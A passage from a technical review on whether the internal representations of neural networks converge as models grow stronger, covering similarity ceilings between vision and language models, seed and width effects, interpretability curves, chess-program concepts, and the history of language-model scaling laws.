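| 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The correlation between vision and language cannot exceed 0.75, however strong the models become. The ratio in the last column equals this ceiling at every level of error, so researchers could in principle estimate the ceiling from imperfect models by dividing the cross-modal score by the same-modality score. This method assumes that the models' errors are unrelated. If two vision models share errors because they share training methods, their similarity will be too high and the estimated ceiling too low.

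The private part depends on the models as well as the data. If a vision model discarded everything that captions cannot convey, and a language model discarded everything that images cannot convey, neither would have a private part and their correlation could reach 1. CLIP's training pushes the model in this direction because, as Huh and colleagues note, the training rewards only information that images and captions share.

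### Measured ceilings between images and text

Koepke and colleagues measured cross-modal and same-modality similarity on ImageNet photographs, using captions of various lengths written by Google's Gemini model. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models and corrected all scores for chance.

The similarity between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of the similarity between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% when measured by RSA. In the toy model, the RSA ratio would mean that the private parts had about 0.7 to 1 times the variance of the shared part.

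The percentage depends on which pair of vision models is used as the baseline. Two vision models from the same family had an RSA score of about 0.95, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a score of about 0.82. In one comparison, DINOv2 and a language model had a score of 0.55, which is 58% of 0.95 but 67% of 0.82.

To find out why CKA and RSA differ so much, Koepke and colleagues reduced each representation to the few directions along which it varies most, then added the other directions back. RSA between DINOv2 and the language model peaked at 0.75 with only three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Those three directions held about 30% of the variation but carried 80% of the weight in CKA, so adding the rest lowered CKA by only 0.01. Between two vision models or two language models, adding the rest lowered RSA by no more than 0.02, so the other directions contain finer structure, rather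 than noise, that models of the same modality share but vision and language models do not.

Herbst and colleagues ran a similar test with mutual k-NN on the Wikipedia pairs and needed about 100 directions to preserve most of the agreement. Three directions may capture the broad arrangement of the images, but the choice of nearest neighbours depends on more detail.

Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions narrowed the gap between vision and language models only up to 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing information is not the only cause of the gap. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images, lengthening the Gemini captions raised RSA from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, with little improvement beyond about 250 words. Language models given the same captions had an RSA of 0.92 to 0.99 with one another. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models both encode fine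 detail but organise it differently.

This is plausible, but two features of the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Two language models read exactly the same caption, while a vision model receives a photograph and a language model receives a description of it. A fairer standard would give two language models independently written descriptions of the same photograph, and they would probably agree less. The researchers also followed the original method of averaging a language model's activations over the whole caption. One extra detail in a 500-word caption barely changes that average, which may be part of why longer captions stop helping.

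It is also unclear where the disagreement lies. Koepke and colleagues place it mainly in how models arrange images within a class, such as different photographs of the same breed of dog. But when they calculated RSA within each class, the cross-modal score was 77% to 85% of the level for vision models, compared with 51% to 58% for all pairs. These percentages have different baselines, so they are not strictly comparable, but they do not show that agreement is lowest within classes.

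On COCO and DOCCI, cross-modal scores were a little over 60% of the within-modality level. This is close to the RSA result, even though the measure, images and captions were different.

### Several captions for one image

All these tests pair each image with one caption, as the argument for identity requires. But in the Wikipedia data that Koepke and colleagues used, 7.1% of captions accompany more than one image, and 24.6% of images have more than one caption. They selected captions with at least five different images and images with at least five different captions, then added the extra items one at a time. Mutual k-NN fell in both cases. When they added machine-written captions, up to 11 per image, mutual k-NN fell from 0.110 to 0.008, while RSA and CKA hardly changed. Adding computer-generated images had the same effect.

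With 12 images per caption and ten neighbours, all ten of an image's neighbours in a good vision model may be other images with the same caption. The language model's neighbours must be different captions, so the two lists then do not overlap, however good the models are.

Koepke and colleagues also tried a version of mutual k-NN that counts each group as one item and includes everything within a fixed distance, and its score remained stable. Many-to-many data can therefore lower the ceiling of ordinary mutual k-NN to nearly 0 while barely changing other scores.

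### Whether stronger models would meet the same ceiling

A ceiling measured with today's models may not apply to stronger ones, because capability affects each source of the gap differently. Errors should shrink as models improve. Information missing from a caption is harder to recover, since even an ideal model cannot infer a dog's pose from a caption that gives no hint of it. But a stronger language model can fill some gaps from background knowledge. Given the name of a famous building, it may be able to infer the building's shape, colour and surroundings. The ceiling for stronger models therefore depends on what can be inferred from a caption combined with extensive background knowledge, which can be much more than a weak model infers.

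Models organise information differently depending on what their training rewards. In tests by Herbst and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which learned from images and text together, scored 0.407 on COCO and 0.445 on DOCCI. The captions therefore contain enough information for scores at least this high, so missing information is not what limits separately trained models to just above 0.3. Qwen3-VL-Embedding may score higher partly because it gives less weight to details that text cannot convey. Training on images alone does not reward this, so separately trained models need not reach the same level just by becoming more capable.

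The 51% to 58% that Koepke and colleagues found by RSA is best described as a plateau within the observed range. Stronger language models did not close the gap, but the study compared them all with the same version of DINOv2, which is not the largest. The result provides little evidence about what would happen if vision models improved as well.

### Networks that differ only in their random start

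Two networks that receive the same photographs can still represent them differently, and missing information cannot explain the difference. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The copies had the same architecture and received the same images in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting values. Their accuracies ranged only from 84.4% to 85.9%.

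The researchers applied RSA to 1,000 test images and squared the correlation to get the shared variance. The first layers were very similar, but by the last layer the copies shared only 44% of the variance (a correlation of about 0.66). The lowest shared variance was 71% for a second architecture and 62% for AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet. In the smaller classifier, changing the random start made about as much difference as training on entirely separate photographs of the same categories.

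The copies' representations of categories were much more similar than their representations of individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the representations within each category and compared only these averages, the shared variance in the last layer was 88%. A network has to separate cats from trucks to classify images correctly, but how it arranges the cats relative to each other doesn't matter. Training leaves that arrangement open, so the random initial weights can influence it.

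Shared variance was highest at the beginning of training and fell as accuracy improved. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, a study of dozens of vision models, also reports that nearly all of the final similarity appears during the first pass through the data, well before accuracy levels off. Much of the similarity between vision models may therefore come from their architecture and the basic statistics of images, and little from the skills they learn later.

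The training method also affects how closely the copies agree. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Switching off 60% of them raised the shared variance in the last layer from 44% to 65%. At 80%, dropout disrupted the arrangement of the categories and agreement fell again. The 44% ceiling therefore depends on the training method and isn't fixed by the architecture or the task.

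Other comparisons give different impressions depending on the similarity score. In *Visual perception of liquids*, 100 networks that differed in their starting values and the order of their training examples had very similar representations by CKA, with a score just below 1 in the first layer. CKA mainly reflects the largest directions of variation, on which these networks may agree best. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares which category two systems favour on each image, and how strongly. By that measure, vision models from different families did not seem to converge on one solution, even when trained on the same images. They were not significantly more similar to each other than two monkeys were.

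Most of the networks in these studies are small by current standards. Koepke and colleagues found an RSA of 0.82 to 0.95 for recent vision models, which suggests that same-modality similarity can be much higher. But their models had related designs and the tests used different images, so size alone may not explain the increase.

### When equal predictions force similar representations

Two networks that make the same predictions might still represent their inputs differently. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, worked out when this is impossible, apart from a linear transformation. Their result covers networks that calculate a representation f(*x*) for each input and have a vector g(*y*) for each possible output, such as a word or a category. The probability of an output depends on the inner product of the two:

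$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\langle f(x),g(y)\rangle}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\langle f(x),g(y')\rangle}}$$

Many image classifiers and language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, have this form. Suppose networks 1 and 2 give exactly the same probabilities for every input. Dividing the probability of one output by that of another removes the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

$$\langle f_1(x),\,g_1(y)-g_1(y')\rangle=\langle f_2(x),\,g_2(y)-g_2(y')\rangle$$

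If each representation contains *M* numbers and the outputs are varied enough, *M* equations of this kind determine f₁(*x*) from f₂(*x*). The solution is f₁(*x*) = *A*f₂(*x*), where *A* is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. A classifier needs at least *M* + 1 categories for this to work. Language models usually have more than enough, because their vocabularies contain tens of thousands of words and word pieces, while their representations contain only a few thousand numbers.

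The theorem applies only to the final representation before the output, which must have the same number of dimensions in both networks. It also assumes that the networks make exactly equal predictions, which in practice would require unlimited data and perfect training.

Even under these assumptions, the theorem does not guarantee a similarity score of 1. Suppose network 1 places three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first input's nearest neighbour is the second. Network 2 stretches the first direction by a factor of three, which moves the second input to (3, 0) and makes the third input the first's nearest neighbour. If network 2 also shrinks its output vectors by a factor of three in that direction, both networks make identical predictions. But the first input has a different nearest neighbour in each network, so mutual k-NN can have a ceiling below 1 even for networks that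 behave identically.

Real networks make only approximately equal predictions, which is a much weaker condition than exact equality. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that predictions can become arbitrarily close while the representations remain very different. They measured this closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and gives little weight to unlikely outputs.

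In their construction, two networks group the inputs into the same clusters but arrange the clusters differently. Making the output vectors longer makes both networks more confident in the right answer without changing the representations. As the length increased from 3 to 18, the divergence between the networks' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the similarity of their representations stayed at about 0.001 or below, even on a score that ignores linear transformations. When a network is almost certain that an image shows a truck, the tiny probabilities it gives to ships and horses barely affect its predictions, but they affect where trucks lie in the representation.

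Nielsen and colleagues found the same pattern in two CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional representations. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost identical, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the similarity of their representations was only 0.55.

They also defined a stricter distance between predictions, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, so that unlikely outputs count too. If this distance is ε and each representation has M numbers, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations cannot exceed 2*M*ε. This guarantee is useful only when ε is less than 1/(2*M), which is about 0.00012 for a representation of 4,096 numbers. Even the small CIFAR-10 classifiers made predictions too far apart for the guarantee to be useful.

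Better performance alone does not force representations to become identical. Language models usually have to spread probability over several possible words, which restricts their representations more than a single correct label does. But Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next words are plausible, so the probabilities of the others may still have little effect on performance.

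### More data and wider networks

Some theoretical arguments suggest that differences between networks with the same kind of input should disappear with enough data. *An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* considers Bayesian learning, in which a learner assigns a probability to every setting of a network's parameters and updates these probabilities as data arrive. With more data, the probability concentrates on the settings that best match the true distribution. Networks with enough capacity then learn the same function and, according to this argument, similar representations.

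The argument assumes that training behaves like ideal Bayesian learning, whereas real training follows one path to one solution. Models that compute the same function may also score as dissimilar, since linear transformations can change similarity scores without changing predictions. The same work proves that networks with different abilities to approximate the true distribution learn distinct representations, and that more data makes those representations differ more. A larger dataset would therefore make two models' representations more similar only if both models were flexible enough to learn the true distribution.

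Greater width can also reduce the effect of random starting values. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of various widths, using fresh data throughout most of the experiments. They adjusted the starting values and learning steps so that networks of every width kept learning features. As width increased, the networks' predictions on individual examples became more alike, and their kernels approached that of the widest network. The variation caused by different random starts was inversely proportional to width. Nielsen and colleagues found that networks with up to 256 neurons per layer also became more similar as they got wider, on a small artificial task.

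The width that Vyas and colleagues needed depended on the task. A width of 128 was nearly enough for a simple set of five million small images, compared with about 512 for ImageNet and about 4,000 for a language model trained on Wikipedia articles. These widths are realistic, as GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. But on ImageNet and in language modelling, narrower networks diverged from wider ones during training. Wider networks stayed similar for longer, but they would also need more width to remain consistent through longer training. Stronger models are usually both wider and trained for longer, so these results do not show whether they will be more alike at the end of training.

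The effect was weaker when networks saw the same training images many times. Their performance on those images still differed at the largest widths tested, although their performance on new images continued to converge. All the networks in each comparison also had the same architecture and training data. Wide networks trained this way could become nearly identical, but models with different architectures, data or objectives would still differ.

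## What could make convergence reverse

A ceiling on similarity would stop it from rising but would not make it fall. For similarity to fall, something that comes with greater capability must push networks apart faster than better learning brings them together. Candidates include spare capacity, training on narrow tasks, and concepts that people do not have. Much of the evidence for these compares a network with people, or one part of a network with another, so it may be irrelevant to whether two strong models would become less alike.

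### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the inner workings of neural networks, conjectured that as networks get stronger, their concepts first become more human-like and then less so. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) after long discussions with Olah. The conjectured curve plots interpretability, or how easily people can understand what a network has learned, against the model's strength.

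Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. With more capacity, the concepts become crisp and interpretability rises again. As an example, Olah said that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected interpretability to keep rising until models reached about human level, then fall as they used concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien.

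Only the rise in interpretability was based on observations, and those were weak. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post a year later, objected that image classifiers may only appear to use human-like concepts, since nobody knew in detail how the networks construct them. When researchers search without constraints for the image that most activates a neuron, the result is often unrecognizable. On the final fall, Olah described his attempt to place the Go program AlphaGo Zero on the curve as wild speculation. Hubinger thought the fall might only reflect the limits of human inspectors, and that interpretability could keep rising, or level off, if AI systems helped inspect the networks.

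A later forum post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, reopened the question for language models. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted that they show the early dip. One-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas Olah had found tiny image models very hard to interpret. The post's author had assumed that this fits the curve, with today's language models still descending into the dip.

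Olah replied that he had drawn the graph for a talk in about 2017 and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He still saw a pattern in some vision models. A model that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer and very hard if it has one, while AlexNet is easier than the one-layer model and InceptionV1 is easier still. But he called these observations unsystematic and offered other possible explanations. The smaller models may have overfitted easy datasets, or the pattern may be specific to vision. In language models, he suspected superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several.

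Even if Olah's curve is right, it describes similarity to people, and two superhuman models could become less like people while staying similar to each other. Suppose a share *p* of the variation in each model's kernel reflects concepts that people also have, and the rest reflects concepts that people lack. Each kernel's correlation with a purely human one is then √*p*. The correlation between the two models' kernels depends on whether the models share the concepts that people lack.

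| Human share *p* | Model and human | Two models, same alien concepts | Two models, unrelated alien concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.2 |

Models that develop alien concepts become less similar to people, whether they share these concepts or not. They become less similar to each other only if each develops different ones. Olah's argument gives no reason to expect that. If the alien concepts are useful because they describe the world well, other strong models might find them too.

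### Spare capacity

A network with far more capacity than its data require can fit the data in many ways, and each training run might settle on a different one. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) found something like this in image classifiers. They trained ResNets, whose depth and width are easy to vary, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ten random starts for each size. They used CKA to compare all pairs of layers, both within a network and between networks from different starts.

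Nguyen and colleagues found that in the larger networks, a long run of consecutive layers had almost the same representation, which they called a block structure. When they compared copies of a small 38-layer network trained from different random starts, the pattern of similarity between layers was about the same as within a single network. In wide and deep networks, layers outside the block were still somewhat similar across starts, but the blocks were highly dissimilar.

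The networks with blocks also classified images more accurately. Making the 38-layer network ten times wider raised its accuracy from 93.8% to 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.3% to 80.5% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, only the wide version had a block. In this case, similarity between models fell in part of the network while capability rose.

The blocks depend on a network's capacity relative to the amount of training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same architectures on fewer images, narrower networks developed blocks as well.

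Two years later, in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, the same researchers traced the blocks to a small number of images that produced enormous activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one run and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture. When the researchers left the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison, the block disappeared in all three runs they examined of a 164-layer network. In one of those runs, leaving out 1% was enough.

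A few images can have a large effect on CKA when a single direction holds nearly all the variation in each network. CKA is then roughly the squared correlation between the images' positions along that direction in the first network and their positions along the corresponding direction in the second. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of the images dominate in the first network and a different 5% dominate in the second, with all other images near zero. The correlation is −0.05/0.95, or about −0.05, and its square is 0.003. CKA would be almost zero even if the two networks arranged the other 90% of the images identically. Mutual k-NN would probably fall much less, because most images would keep their neighbours.

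The blocks also seem to contribute little to performance. Nguyen and colleagues found that a simple classifier predicted the category little better from the end of a block than from its start. Removing some of the layers inside a block hardly changed the network's accuracy. In the later work, a training penalty on any direction that held more than 20% of the variation eliminated the blocks with no loss of accuracy. Starting from a network already trained on other data reduced them, and so did some other common training methods. These methods also made separate runs more alike.

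Spare capacity probably wouldn't separate models if data grew along with model size. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to converge, but their argument assumes sufficient data, so it doesn't conflict with the finding about small datasets. Experiments by Vyas and colleagues support this view, since greater width most clearly made networks more alike when the training data were fresh. Modern language models usually train on many more tokens than they have parameters. The block structure would be a better guide to future models if developers ran short of new data but kept enlarging their models. The block structure study left large and varied datasets, such as those for language, to later work.

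### Specialised training

Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks. A program that predicts the structure of proteins and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common. For a narrow purpose, a shortcut may work better than an accurate representation of the world. Huh and colleagues add that such shortcuts could become necessary for further progress in particular fields, especially if energy and computing power limit scaling.

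In a small example from their own data, CLIP became less similar to language models after further training on ImageNet's fixed categories. This compares the same model before and after that training, so differences in architecture can't explain the fall. But the further training also involved a loss of breadth, because CLIP had learned from captions that describe far more than a category.

Reinforcement learning could have a similar effect on language models. In this training, a model attempts a task and receives a reward for success, for example when its program passes a set of tests. The reward does not directly encourage preserving distinctions that don't affect the result. If two developers reward different skills, their models' representations could become less similar while both models improve. But such training normally starts from a model with broad knowledge, and developers can reward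 many kinds of task at once, which Huh and colleagues would expect to favour convergence.

The main uncertainty is whether narrow training replaces general structure or adds to it. Koepke and colleagues found that post-trained models fit the old trend worse than base models do, which suggests that post-training changes representations somewhat. This does not show that similarity fell, because the two groups contained different models and the measure was how well a line predicted similarity, not how high similarity was.

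Milder training has had mixed effects on how closely language models match the brain. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests across many tasks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* describes one study in which it improved the match to human brain activity by 6% on average, and another that found no significant benefit after controlling for model size. Fine-tuning on moral reasoning, a narrower subject, brought no consistent improvement. None of these studies found a reversal or measured similarity between models.

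The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues more generally that convergence may be fragile. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to move quickly through water, but those shapes also depend on having a backbone. Squid, which move through the same water without a backbone, look quite different. The essay argues that networks may likewise share abstractions only while their architectures, data and training pressures remain similar. A particular concern in the essay is adding more reinforcement learning after the initial training.

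An image classifier that agrees with people about ordinary photographs can label an apple as a toaster after a change to the pixels that people barely notice. Classifiers that process each image at several resolutions make more human-like errors, so the similarity to people depends partly on architecture. These examples compare networks with people, but similar tests could reveal hidden differences between networks. Two models might share nearly all their neighbours on ordinary photographs but few on inputs optimised to separate them.

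One reply in the comments is that the most important pressures are nearly universal, since any capable system has to predict accurately and use limited time and memory efficiently. If those pressures are enough to determine a system's abstractions, changing the training task would alter only the details.

A direct test would measure how similar a language model's representations are to those of several other models before, during and after reinforcement learning, using inputs from both the rewarded tasks and unrelated subjects. A copy of the model could receive the same amount of further training on general text, to show how much change comes from additional training alone. If specialisation reversed convergence, similarity on unrelated subjects would fall while performance on the rewarded tasks improved.

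### Chess concepts outside human knowledge

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for concepts that people do not already have. They taught some of these concepts to four grandmasters, who improved at choosing AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrate them.

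The search treats a concept as a direction in the network's activations. If **r**⁺ is the activation vector for a position that involves the concept and **r**⁻ is the vector for one that does not, the method looks for a direction **v** that satisfies

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{r}^{+}\;\geq\;\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{r}^{-}$$

for as many pairs of positions as possible. It also favours directions that involve few neurons. The researchers then kept the concepts that were both new compared with human play and possible to teach.

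*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the work, also compared how AlphaZero's network represents positions from its own games and from human games. In layer 19, the positions from its own games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and those from human games spanned 7,857. The difference of about 5% suggests that AlphaZero's play contains something human play lacks. But the count weights every direction equally, however little the activations vary along it, so it doesn't show how much the two sets would differ on a similarity score.

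AlphaZero also shares many concepts with people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately estimate many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although it had never seen a human game and its training did not reward human-like play. A program can therefore gain new concepts as it becomes superhuman without losing the familiar ones. People could also learn the new concepts that Schut and colleagues describe, but the team had selected concepts that could be taught and may have excluded stranger ones.

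Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues are more pessimistic. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they infer that the representations a network uses to win games diverge from human thinking. They studied a different chess network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. They trained simple classifiers to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the activations in four of its 18 layers. The best method was right about 80% to 85% of the time in the early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% of the time by layer 15.

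However, all those layers belong to the same network, and a position passes through all of them before the network chooses a move. The late layers help select that move and may drop information that the early layers have already used. To show that stronger play makes networks less human, researchers would need to repeat the test on networks of different strengths.

Neither chess program shows that strong models diverge from one another. All chess programs play by the same rules, so a concept that helps one win should help another. Researchers could test this by training two superhuman programs separately, finding the non-human concepts in the first, and looking for them in the second. If the second program usually had them too, AlphaZero would be an example of convergence beyond human knowledge.

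### Similar representations, different reasoning

Models could also agree on how to represent a problem while differing in how they solve it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems. They took 200 problems each from GSM8K (mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), HellaSwag (common sense) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions). The main analysis used 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters, which form 91 pairs.

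The 14 models were more similar to one another on hard problems, which four or fewer of them solved, than on easy ones, which ten or more solved.

| Comparison | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, 14 models | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| Shared nearest neighbours, *k* = 5 | 0.645 | 0.584 |
| CKA at the 70-billion scale | 0.901 | 0.839 |
| CKA, mathematics only | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The pattern was clear in science and in the questions about misconceptions, negligible in common sense and reversed in mathematics. After seeing the results, Usama and Chang suggested that few methods give the right answer in arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, while several methods work in other subjects. They also proposed that, on hard problems, models spread their attention thinly over the whole text, which makes their representations less distinctive.

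The high CKA scores are hard to interpret on their own, because the models have thousands of neurons per layer while the hard group had only 201 problems and the easy group 224. Two unrelated sets of random activations with 4,096 neurons would score about 0.95 on either group. The difference in group size would change that score by only about 0.005, so it doesn't explain the gap of 0.067. The neighbour scores, which hardly depend on the number of neurons, support the same conclusion. Within a single subject, though, the groups are smaller and may be less equal in size, so the number of problems could explain some of the differences between subjects.

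The inversion concerns the difficulty of problems, not the capability of models. It would predict a reversal only if solving a problem causes models to represent it differently, because stronger models would then diverge as they solved more of the hard problems. Alternatively, all the models may encode the wording of hard problems alike, in which case similarity on those problems would stay high even after models learned to solve them. Testing models of different strength on the same problems would distinguish these explanations. The results at the 70-billion scale show no sign of a fall, since they are slightly higher than the others for both groups, though by less than their margins of error.

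Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models' representations thus seem to be much more similar when encoding a question than when producing an answer. Because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, published trend lines could stay level or keep rising even if stronger models diverged only in their later layers.

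A further experiment tested whether the models use what they share. A classifier trained to predict which of one model's answers were correct was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions that the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a test on more problems. These directions therefore seem to have little influence on the answers, but the classifier was so weak that it may have missed the important ones.

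The comparison with untrained models looks like the best evidence that training makes models' representations less similar. Untrained networks, whose connection strengths are random, had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Their share of common neighbours was also higher (0.592 against 0.435), so width alone can't explain the difference. Untrained networks of similar design probably preserve superficial features of a text, such as its length and last word, and so agree about which texts are close. Training replaces some of that agreement with agreement about meaning. An initial fall of this kind is compatible with the later rise among trained models that the published trend lines show.

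### Which arguments rest on comparisons between models

The arguments differ most in whether anyone has compared models of different capability with each other.

| Argument | Main comparison | Similarity between models |
|---|---|---|
| Olah's curve | Networks and human concepts | Not measured |
| Spare capacity | Random starts of small and large image classifiers | Fell in some layers as accuracy rose |
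| Specialised training | CLIP before and after training on ImageNet | Fell, with a narrower task |
| Non-human chess concepts | One program's play and human play | Not measured |
| Different reasoning | Language models on hard and easy problems | Lower on easy problems, with no fall at larger sizes |

According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, one study found that widening language models without improving their performance can make them worse at predicting brain activity. This is a drop in similarity between models and brains rather than among models.

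Spare capacity has the best direct evidence as a cause of reversal, but that evidence comes from small datasets. Developers can also remove the run-specific block structure without losing accuracy, so they have no reason to keep it. Specialised training has less evidence behind it but seems the more likely cause of a lasting reversal, because developers would accept narrower representations if those made a system better at the work they want it to do.

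## What past breaks in scaling trends teach

No one has measured the similarity of representations in models strong enough to show whether convergence reverses. Other trends in machine learning have a longer record, so researchers can compare many early forecasts with results from larger models. Some forecasts stayed accurate over a hundredfold increase in computation. Others failed, either because the trend changed direction or because measurements on small models were biased.

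### Loss laws that held

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the loss of language models follows a power law in parameter count, data and computation. For computation *C*, the loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), so ten times as much computation lowers it by about 11%. According to OpenAI's page about the paper (2020), some of the trends span more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the top of their range but noted that the loss must level off eventually because text is partly unpredictable.

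A harder test is to predict the performance of models left out of the fit. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a loss law to models of particle-physics data, using 136 combinations of model size and computing budget. It then tests the law on five models trained afterwards with up to 113 times the largest budget in the fit. The predicted losses were off by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at most. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a page about a family of language models, cites a 2026 post by Will Held and the Marin Community on scaling laws that extrapolate 300 times past the fit.

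Loss forecasts can still go wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the most widely used loss formula and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for alternative curves that fitted each set at least as well as the standard method's curve. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training budget, the estimates of how much computation a model would need to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of that spread came from imperfect fitting, but in an artificial example, the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

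These results conflict less than they seem to, because loss falls so slowly with computation that a small error in the loss corresponds to a large error in computation. With an exponent of 0.05, a 1% error in the loss corresponds to an error of about 22% in computation, and a 10% error corresponds to an almost sevenfold one. Forecasts of the computation needed to reach a given loss are therefore much less certain than forecasts of the loss itself, which have a good record.

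### The revised recipe for spending computation

The 2020 paper also contained a forecast that failed. A developer with a fixed computing budget *C* can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Kaplan and colleagues estimated that, for a given budget, loss is lowest when *N* grows in proportion to *C*^0.73 and *D* to *C*^0.27. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and estimated both exponents at about 0.50.

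| Increase in computation | Model size (2020) | Data (2020) | Model size (2022) | Data (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

Developers had been following the older advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same computing budget, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter, became a rule of thumb, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher.

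Researchers still disagree about what went wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, the plan for reducing the size of training updates over time, which Kaplan and colleagues had kept the same for short and long runs. Hoffmann's team also noted that most of the earlier models were small and that the trend curves slightly at larger sizes. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced most of the error to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter count, which left out the embedding, the part of a network that turns each token into a vector. By Pearce and Song's formula, the embedding makes up about half of a model with 10 million other parameters, but under 5% of one with a billion.

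Pearce and Song simulated the 2022 loss law over the 2020 range of model sizes. They got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78 when they did not count embedding parameters. They also trained five tiny models, for which the exponent was 0.49 with embedding parameters and 0.74 without them. Changing the schedule had much less effect.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues reproduced another fit from the 2020 paper, with an exponent of 0.88. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts that they reached 0.50 after correcting how they counted operations, how long they warmed up the learning rate and how they tuned the optimiser. The explanations overlap, and all support an exponent near 0.50.

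The 2022 paper also needed correction. Its third estimation method gave an exponent of 0.46 for model size, while the other two gave 0.50 and 0.49. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the third fit was poor. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had biased the published numbers. The confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, while Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500. The corrected fit agreed with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the 2022 paper's advice holds under a range of changes to the analysis.

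The 2020 data contained warnings. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their laws contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, because the recommended amount of data grew too slowly to support the predicted loss. They concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point. They also saw that the trend looked less clean when they counted all the parameters, and took this as a reason to leave out the embedding parameters.

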